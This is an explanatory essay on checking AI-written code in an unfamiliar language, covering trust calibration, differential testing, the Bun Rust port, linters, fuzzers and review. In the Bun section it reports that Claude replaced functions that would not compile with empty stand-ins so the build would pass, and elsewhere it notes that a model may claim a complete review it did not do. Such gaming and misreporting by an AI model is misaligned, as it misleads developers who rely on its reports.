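Accepting a wrong answer does extra harm because the person then counts it as a success when judging the next one. The employer in the earlier example raised their estimate of the chance that the programmer was strong from 50 to 86 percent after one success on a hard task. That estimate should rise only to 59 percent if the employer would have accepted half of all failed attempts as successes, and not at all if they would have accepted every failed attempt.

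People are most impressed when a model appears to succeed at a hard task, which is often where they are least able to check its work. A developer who sees the model write an elaborate piece of Go code that seems to work may therefore trust its Go more than the evidence justifies.

### Gell-Mann amnesia and its opposite

Even someone who notices a model's errors in a field they know may fail to doubt its answers in other fields. The novelist Michael Crichton described the same habit in newspaper readers in a 2002 talk. A reader finds an article on a subject they know well full of mistakes, sometimes with cause and effect reversed, then turns the page and reads the foreign news as if it were more reliable. Crichton called this Gell-Mann amnesia because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann.

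A developer has Gell-Mann amnesia if they keep finding defects in a model's Python but trust its Go, a language they don't know, because nothing in it looks wrong. Experts see more errors in their own field partly because they can detect more there, so seeing none in an unfamiliar field is only weak evidence that the model is more reliable in that field.

Crichton contrasted the newspaper reader with a court, where an old maxim says that a witness who is false in one thing is false in everything. Applying this rule to a model leads to the opposite of the reader's mistake. Someone who tried OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B in Go, where it did badly, and then refused to use it for anything would have rejected one of the better Python models in the comparison of twelve languages.

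How much an error in one field should lower trust in another depends on whether failures in the two fields are correlated. One in six Python changes was faulty, and the measured gaps between languages suggested a failure rate of 17 to 33 percent in Go. A reader with Gell-Mann amnesia would expect a rate near zero, and one who applied the court's maxim would expect a rate near 100 percent.

No published experiment appears to have tested Gell-Mann amnesia directly with language models. A proper test would have experts find a model's errors in their own field and then, some time later, decide how far to rely on it in another. In the closest study, Vafa and colleagues found that for most pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's beliefs about how the other would be answered. That could be a form of amnesia, or a reasonable judgement that the two questions were barely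 related. Participants also gave their new estimate straight after seeing the answer, so they had no time to forget it.

There is better evidence that people can reject a model too readily. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. According to a talk about the study on the podcast Colloquy, people judged Dewey's answers helpful 95 percent of the time. In the experiment, about 900 parents and expectant parents read some of the exceptions, which were real questions with useless answers from Dewey. One group saw answers that misunderstood the question as a person might, such as explaining where to install a car seat when someone had asked which brand to buy. The other group saw stranger answers, such as recommending a brand of baby food in reply to the same question. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer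 as equally useless.

The strange answers reduced belief in Dewey's performance by 80 percent more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39 percent of the people who had seen the strange answers chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the other group. The shares who went on to use Dewey were 1.3 and 3.3 percent, respectively.

All the answers in this experiment concerned parenting, so it shows people rejecting a model within one field. The trivia study comes closer to showing rejection across fields, because participants lowered their ratings of an AI in topics where they had already underrated it. Neither study shows which mistake is more common among people who use a model for work. The developer is probably more at risk of amnesia, because nothing in unread Go code will remind them of the defects they found in Python.

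### What makes expectations more accurate

Telling people how a model has done makes their expectations more accurate, up to a point. In the trivia study by Kelly and colleagues, people without feedback rated an AI 2.2 points higher than another person, relative to their own scores. After 16 sets with feedback, the gap between estimates for an AI and an equally good person had fallen to about 0.6 points for strong players and 0.2 for weak ones. Most of the adjustment came in the first four to six sets, or roughly 50 to 70 questions. Estimates for individual topics improved much less, even though participants had seen results for 48 questions in each.

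Describing the AI in less human terms also helped in one experiment. Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants 60 mathematics problems, half of them easy for people and half hard. For each problem, participants chose either a person or an AI and saw whether their choice solved it. They then made a final choice for ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which would solve an average of 14.4 out of 20. Using the AI for everything would solve 13.2.

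Some participants saw an AI called "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others read about a "black box", described without any comparison to a person.

| | "Morgan" | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| Made the best choice | 55% | 73% |

The groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In an earlier round with about 150 people per group, the black-box description also made people less likely to use the AI for everything, but it did not lead more of them to the best choice. Many participants misjudged which problems were hard for humans. For the second round, the researchers labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level.

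Showing people examples of a model's failures is less certain to help. People change their minds more often after an error than after a success, so a list of the model's worst mistakes would probably make them more cautious. None of these studies tested whether it would make them more accurate, and the Dewey results suggest that the strangest mistakes would influence them too much.

Before each review, the developer could instead write down how likely they think the change is to be sound. After 40 changes, they could compare these predictions with the results, separately for each kind of task. For Go, they would still need a person or a tool to check which changes were sound.

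## Checking code you cannot read against behaviour you know

The developer cannot judge the model's Go code by reading it, but they can run it, which helps a lot if they already know what it should do. Suppose the shop has taken orders for two years through a Python program that the developer knows well. That program's outputs are known to be right, with rare exceptions, so they can serve as reference behaviour. The developer can have the model rewrite the program in Go, run both versions on the same inputs and examine every difference. Programmers call this differential testing.

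In most testing, somebody has to work out the right answer for each input, but when a program is rewritten, the old version supplies it. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fuzzing for Porting Programs* (2025), language models also make rewrites practical, when a senior engineer would once have accepted one only as a last resort.

### Ten thousand orders and twelve differences

The developer first takes 10,000 random requests from several months of records, along with a copy of the database from before those requests were made. They replace customers' names and addresses with invented ones, but keep oddities such as accents and very long street names, since these often cause trouble.

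They then run the Python program twice on all the requests. Any difference between the two runs must come from something that changes every time, such as the date or a random order number. They fix the clock, leave the order numbers out of the comparison and repeat until the two runs match. After that, they run the Go version, starting from the same copy of the database. They compare the stored records as well as the replies to customers, because a service can send the right reply and store the wrong data.

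Suppose 12 of the 10,000 requests produce different results. The developer sorts them by what went wrong and reduces each request to the smallest version that still shows the difference. The developer finds three causes for the 12 differences.

| Requests | Situation | Python | Go | Right under the shop's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Tax comes to exactly 62.5 cents | 62 cents | 63 cents | Go |
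| 4 | A 39-character address with accents, where the limit is 40 | Accepts it | Rejects it | Python |
| 2 | Loyalty points after a refund of $1.50 | Removes 2 | Removes 1 | Python |

All three come from operations that look alike in the two languages. Python's length function counts the characters in text, while Go's counts bytes, and an accented letter usually takes two. When Python divides whole numbers it rounds down, so −150 divided by 100 gives −2, but Go drops the remainder and gives −1. Without knowing any of this, the developer can see from the shop's rules on addresses and refunds that the Go version is wrong. They can then send the model the two failing cases and ask for a repair.

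The tax difference is harder because the old program was wrong. Python rounds an exact half to the nearest even number, so 62.5 becomes 62, while Go's usual rounding function gives 63. If the shop's tax rules say half a cent rounds up, the Python program has been undercharging for two years. A developer who assumed the old program was always right would have told the model to break correct code.

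Even so, it is probably best for the Go version to copy the old mistake at first. Once every other difference is gone, the developer can correct the rounding separately and check that only those six answers change. If they correct it straight away, every later run will report six expected differences, and a seventh will be easy to overlook.

After each repair, they should run all 10,000 requests again, since a repair can break something else. Version 1.4.2 of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, fixed a fault that version 1.4.1 had introduced.

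The failure rate counts changes, not requests, so 12 requests in 10,000 does not mean a failure rate of 0.12 percent. If the model delivered the rewrite as 12 changes, the comparison has found faults in two of them, or 17 percent. At the forecast rate of one in three, the developer would expect about four faulty changes, so they should not assume that the other ten are sound.

### What a clean run shows

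Suppose the repaired Go version now matches on every request. That is still weak evidence, because the developer used these same requests to guide the repairs. They need to test another 10,000 that the model has not seen. If those all match too, then by the rule of three the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.03 percent of ordinary requests get a different answer. For a shop with 2,000 orders a day, that could still mean up to 18 different answers a month.

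The limit applies only to requests like the recorded ones. A kind of order that arrives once in 50,000 requests will be missing from about four in five samples of 10,000. So the developer should add unusual cases by hand, such as an empty basket or an order placed on 29 February.

More seriously, the ignored database error from the first section would pass this procedure. The test database never fails, so both versions store every order and give the same replies. To expose the defect, the developer has to test with a failing database. They can replay a few hundred requests with the database disconnected or set to refuse writes. The Python program then reports an error, while the Go service confirms the order. They could do the same with a full disk, a slow network or a payment company that does not answer.

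A longer comparison can use live traffic. Willison (2026) describes a team at Reco that had a model rebuild JSONata, a language for querying data, in Go. The existing tests helped the team get a working version in seven hours for $400 of model use. The team then ran the old and new versions in parallel for a week, which is called a shadow deployment. For an order service, customers would get only the old version's replies. The new version would need its own copy of the database, and it would have to be kept from real payments so that customers weren't charged twice.

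Any comparison of this kind can miss some defects. If the old program has a mistake and the new one copies it, the answers match. Attackers also send requests that no customer ever has, and both programs may have the same security hole.

Replaying requests one at a time doesn't test what happens when two customers order the last item at the same moment. The developer could send many requests at once with Go's race detector on. The detector reports when two parts of a running program use the same memory without coordinating, but only if that happens during the test. It would also miss two requests that both read "one left" from the database.

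Speed and memory use need their own measurements. Bun's developers found that the last version before a rewrite leaked about 3 megabytes each time it bundled one project, so it was using 6,745 megabytes after 2,000 repeats, compared with 609 in the new version. A test that compared the outputs of ten repeats would have missed the leak.

Matching answers are also weak evidence that anyone can maintain the code. In *A Game of Robot Telephone*, a programmer passed a small Go program through a chain of model rewrites in other languages and then back into Go. The final program still gave the right answer, but it was nearly five times as long and full of coding conventions from the other languages. This was one trial with one program, but someone who checked only the answer would have missed both problems.

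### The Bun port

The largest published example of this approach is the rewrite of Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 to move Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. He is therefore an interested party, although he is frank about what went wrong.

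Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner asked for a close translation with as few changes in behaviour as possible, and left improvements for later. Up to 64 Claude sessions worked at once. The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

The reference behaviour was Bun's existing test suite. Because the suite is written in TypeScript, it tests Bun from outside and works whatever language Bun is written in. On one version of Linux it contains 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks. The first full run on the project's test servers had failures in 972 test files, and two days later 23 were left. Before Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, every test passed on every platform, with none deleted or skipped, and he confirmed by hand that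 the tests were running.

That last precaution was sensible because earlier, when Sumner had asked for all the code to compile, Claude had replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. The code then compiled, but tests that used those functions would have failed.

The tests still missed some regressions, meaning things that had worked before the rewrite and then broke. By 8 July, Bun's developers knew of 19 and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, as in the order program. In Zig, an assertion (a check that some condition holds) is an ordinary function, so any code inside it always runs. The Rust version that Claude chose is removed from the finished, or release, build, along with any code inside it. One of these assertions also added a file to the list that the development server reloads. Debug builds worked,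 but in release builds the file was never added and reloading sometimes failed. The Go developer should therefore run their comparison on the exact compiled program they mean to deploy.

Another regression appeared only in large projects. Claude had used 64 as a placeholder for a storage setting that should have been 2,048, and said so in a comment. This cut the number of file names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit. The lower limit also triggered an old off-by-one error that Claude had copied from the Zig code.

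The port needed more work after the merge. In early June, *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog* (Sumner, 2026) described more than 2,300 leftover notes in the code. Many were out of date, but some marked "real small bugs". Bun released version 1.4.0, its first in Rust, on 20 August (Bun, 2026). An update on 4 September fixed several regressions in it, including one that made some web requests stop too early and another that could lose the end of a download (Bun, 2026). Version 1.4.0 also contained many new features, so the port may not have caused these regressions.

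The old program was often at fault. Sumner's team counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. Prisma (2026), which hosts customers' applications, had encountered memory leaks in the Zig version and database connections that did not recover after a machine was paused. It tested the Rust version for the same problems and found that they were gone.

The nineteen known regressions include only those noticed before the general release. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, which seems very good, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists what a similar project would need, including an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests. Sumner also read a lot of the Rust alongside the Zig. The developer with the order program knows the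 original just as well, but cannot read the result and has far fewer checks.

Many people have no old program to compare with. In that case, the developer could ask the model for a Python version first, review it, and have the model translate it into Go. This doubles the code but lets them review it in a language they can read. If one Python change in six is faulty and they find 60 percent of the defects, about one change in 15 will still pass a defect on to the Go version. That is much better than one in three, provided comparing the two versions catches the translation mistakes.

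### Compilers, linters and fuzzers

Comparison works only where there is known behaviour to compare against, and some parts of a program have none. A programmer asked an online forum, *How do you audit LLM code in programming languages you don't know?* (syx, 2026). One reply recommended turning on every compiler warning, running automatic analysers and asking a second model. Several others said that it could not be done, or that the only answer was to learn the language. These replies are opinions, but most of the suggestions can be assessed one by one.

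The compiler is the easiest check to run. Go's compiler takes seconds and rejects mismatched types, missing imports and unused variables. It applies the same fixed rules to everyone's code, so the model's misunderstandings do not affect its results. But a program can satisfy all those rules and still do the wrong thing, such as ignoring a database error.

Stricter languages catch more bugs. Rust's compiler normally rejects code that uses memory after freeing it, which had been a common kind of bug in Bun. But it relaxes some of its rules inside blocks the programmer marks "unsafe", and Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 such blocks a week after the merge. A user who hears that a language prevents a class of bug should ask how much of the code is exempt.

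A linter is a program that searches code for suspicious patterns. A free Go linter called errcheck lists places where a program calls a function that can fail and ignores the error, which is the defect that lost the shop's orders. It may be the most useful check for the least effort, since the developer could install it in a few minutes and ask the model to deal with everything on the list. They would then have to check how the model did so, because errcheck's standard settings don't report errors assigned to an underscore, Go's way of discarding a value on purpose. It also doesn't report code that writes the error to a log and then confirms the order anyway.

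Linters are as independent of the model as compilers are, but they detect only patterns somebody has programmed into them. They also raise false alarms, which a person who cannot read the language will struggle to dismiss. A developer who does not know that Go functions return errors might never think to look for errcheck. Asking a Go programmer which linters they use would take five minutes and could help more than a day of reading.

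A fuzzer automatically generates huge numbers of inputs and runs a program on them. On its own it mostly finds crashes and hangs, but it can also find wrong answers if it has an old program to compare against. *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs* (2024) describes Flourine, a tool that feeds generated inputs to both the original program and a model's Rust translation and checks that the outputs agree, so nobody has to write tests beforehand.

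Fuzzing takes computer time and some setup. It complements recorded requests well because it does not depend on what the model or the user thought to test. After the merge, Bun began fuzzing all its parsers (the parts that read code and data files) around the clock. A hundred billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes. Some of those faults may be older than the port, but the test suite, with more than a million checks, had caught none of them. A fuzzer that only varied customers' orders would still miss the ignored database error, because the database would keep working.

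### Tests written by the user or by a model

The developer can write tests in Python for the Go service. The tests send requests to the running service over the network and check the replies, just as Bun's TypeScript tests check a program in Rust. One person who answered syx had checked a whole project this way without looking at its Python code. They described in detail every scenario they cared about, had the model write a script that ran them all, and then tested the system with a realistic volume of transactions. The first design failed badly under that load, and they blamed their own plan, not the model.

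Such tests catch misunderstood requests well, because the user knows what they wanted. Ten scenarios take perhaps an hour. If the user decides the expected answers, the tests' errors are independent of the model's, but the tests still miss cases the user overlooks, such as failed writes.

Tests written by the model can repeat the mistakes in its code. Ronacher, who used a model to port the template engine MiniJinja to Go, thinks that a good test suite may now be worth more than the code, and that tests with good coverage are getting easier to generate. But coverage only measures which lines of the program ran. If the code wrongly removes one loyalty point for a $1.50 refund, the model can write a test that expects the same result, and the test will pass.

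Reading the tests is a weak check, since the programmers studied by Kaufman and colleagues missed about half of the wrong assertions models had written. Running the tests on the old program works better. If a test fails there, either the test is wrong or it has revealed something new about the old program, and the developer can find out which in a language they know. Tests that pass on the Python version and fail on the Go version show where the two behave differently.

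The developer can also check whether the tests catch faults. They could ask the model to break a copy of the service in ten ways, for example by removing the stock check, and count how many the tests detect. If the tests still pass without the stock check, they would also miss its accidental removal.

### A second model as reviewer

Sumner relied heavily on model reviewers. At least two separate Claude sessions looked for faults in each piece of work. They saw the edit but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one example Sumner gives, the new code handed a block of memory to another library to close later, then freed the memory immediately. The library would have used the memory after it was freed, then freed it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewer caught the error.

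Model reviewers can find defects that a compiler accepts, including some that few people would spot. They cost about 50 cents a review in tests by Kaddour and colleagues. But reviewers of this kind missed all 19 of Bun's known regressions.

Review by a language model is the least independent check described here, because the reviewer can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. Sumner used the same model for both jobs, and even models from different companies often make the same wrong prediction. A model may also report a complete review without having opened every file.

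The second model's approval is therefore of little use, but a specific complaint can be very useful because the developer can test it. They can ask the model for a request that makes the service give a wrong answer, and then send that request. If the service fails, they have found a defect, however unreliable the reviewer usually is. If it works, they have lost a minute. Complaints about style or structure can't be tested this way.

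They can also test the reviewer on planted defects, for example by using a short script to delete ten error checks from a copy of the Go code. A reviewer that finds nine of the ten is evidently useful for that kind of defect, though perhaps not for others.

### Paying an expert to read a few changes

A Go expert can find problems the other checks miss, such as unsafe use of shared memory or a structure that will be hard to change later. The expert's errors are also largely independent of the model's, unless the expert uses a model to review the code, so the developer should ask them not to. The expert will not know the shop's refund policy, so comparing the program with the old one is a better way to check that.

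An expert can also test the forecast that one Go change in three is faulty. Reading ten randomly chosen changes at 15 minutes each would take two and a half hours and cost $375 at $150 an hour. The developer would expect about three of the ten to be faulty if the forecast is right, and about one at most if the fault rate in Go is no higher than the 10 percent they first saw in Python.

They can update the forecast by treating it as a few imaginary reviews. If they count it as six reviews, two of which found a faulty change, and then find k faulty changes in ten real reviews, the new estimate is (2 + k) / 16.

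| Faulty changes in 10 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 3 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 10 | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 35% | 13% |
| 1 | 9% | 39% | 19% |
| 3 | 26% | 6% | 31% |
| 6 | 6% | under 0.1% | 50% |

If the expert finds nothing, the forecast was probably too pessimistic, since a clean result is about 20 times as likely at the lower rate. One faulty change would leave it fairly unclear whether the forecast was right. Three would support the forecast, and six would suggest that this model does worse in Go than the published comparisons imply. Ten expert reviews give only this rough evidence, but they are far better than the developer's own reading. A developer who detects a tenth of faulty changes would find nothing in ten changes 71 percent of the time, even if one in three were faulty.

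The expert has to see the changes as the model first delivered them. If the developer has already repaired the defects that errcheck and the comparison found, the expert will find fewer, and a correct forecast will look too high. Alternatively, the developer can keep a list of those repairs and add them to the expert's count.

Experts also miss faults. If this one notices 80 percent of faulty changes, the chance of a clean result when one in three changes is faulty rises from 2 to about 5 percent. Experts may also object to code that works, as the maintainers in METR's study did with some patches that their own projects had merged. The developer can reduce such objections by asking the expert to say, for each defect, what would go wrong for a customer.

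The developer should search the changes the expert did not read for defects similar to those the expert found. If two of three defects are ignored errors, for example, the developer can run errcheck on the rest of the service. Random sampling could easily miss the payment code, so the developer should pay separately for a full reading of it.

### Learning enough Go to read it

The last option is to raise the developer's own detection rate. By the earlier figures, each defect found in review saves 270 minutes, so at a failure rate of one in three, finding every defect would save an average of 90 minutes per change. If reading and testing take 15 minutes, a review saves more time than it takes once the developer finds more than one defect in six. The developer now finds one in ten, which is not far below that.

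If two days of study, or 16 hours, raised their detection rate to a half, each review would take 15 minutes and save 45. At a net saving of 30 minutes per change, they would recover the study time after 32 changes. But somebody new to a language reads slowly. If each change still took an hour to read, they would have to find two-thirds of the defects before reading became worthwhile, and two days of study probably wouldn't be enough for that.

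A learner is also more likely to make the same mistakes as the model than it may seem. A Python programmer and a model trained on a great deal of Python may both expect a failed write in Go to stop the program without any further code. So the most useful thing to learn first is where Go differs from Python. The differences in the order program are a good place to start, because each comes with an example from a program the developer already understands.
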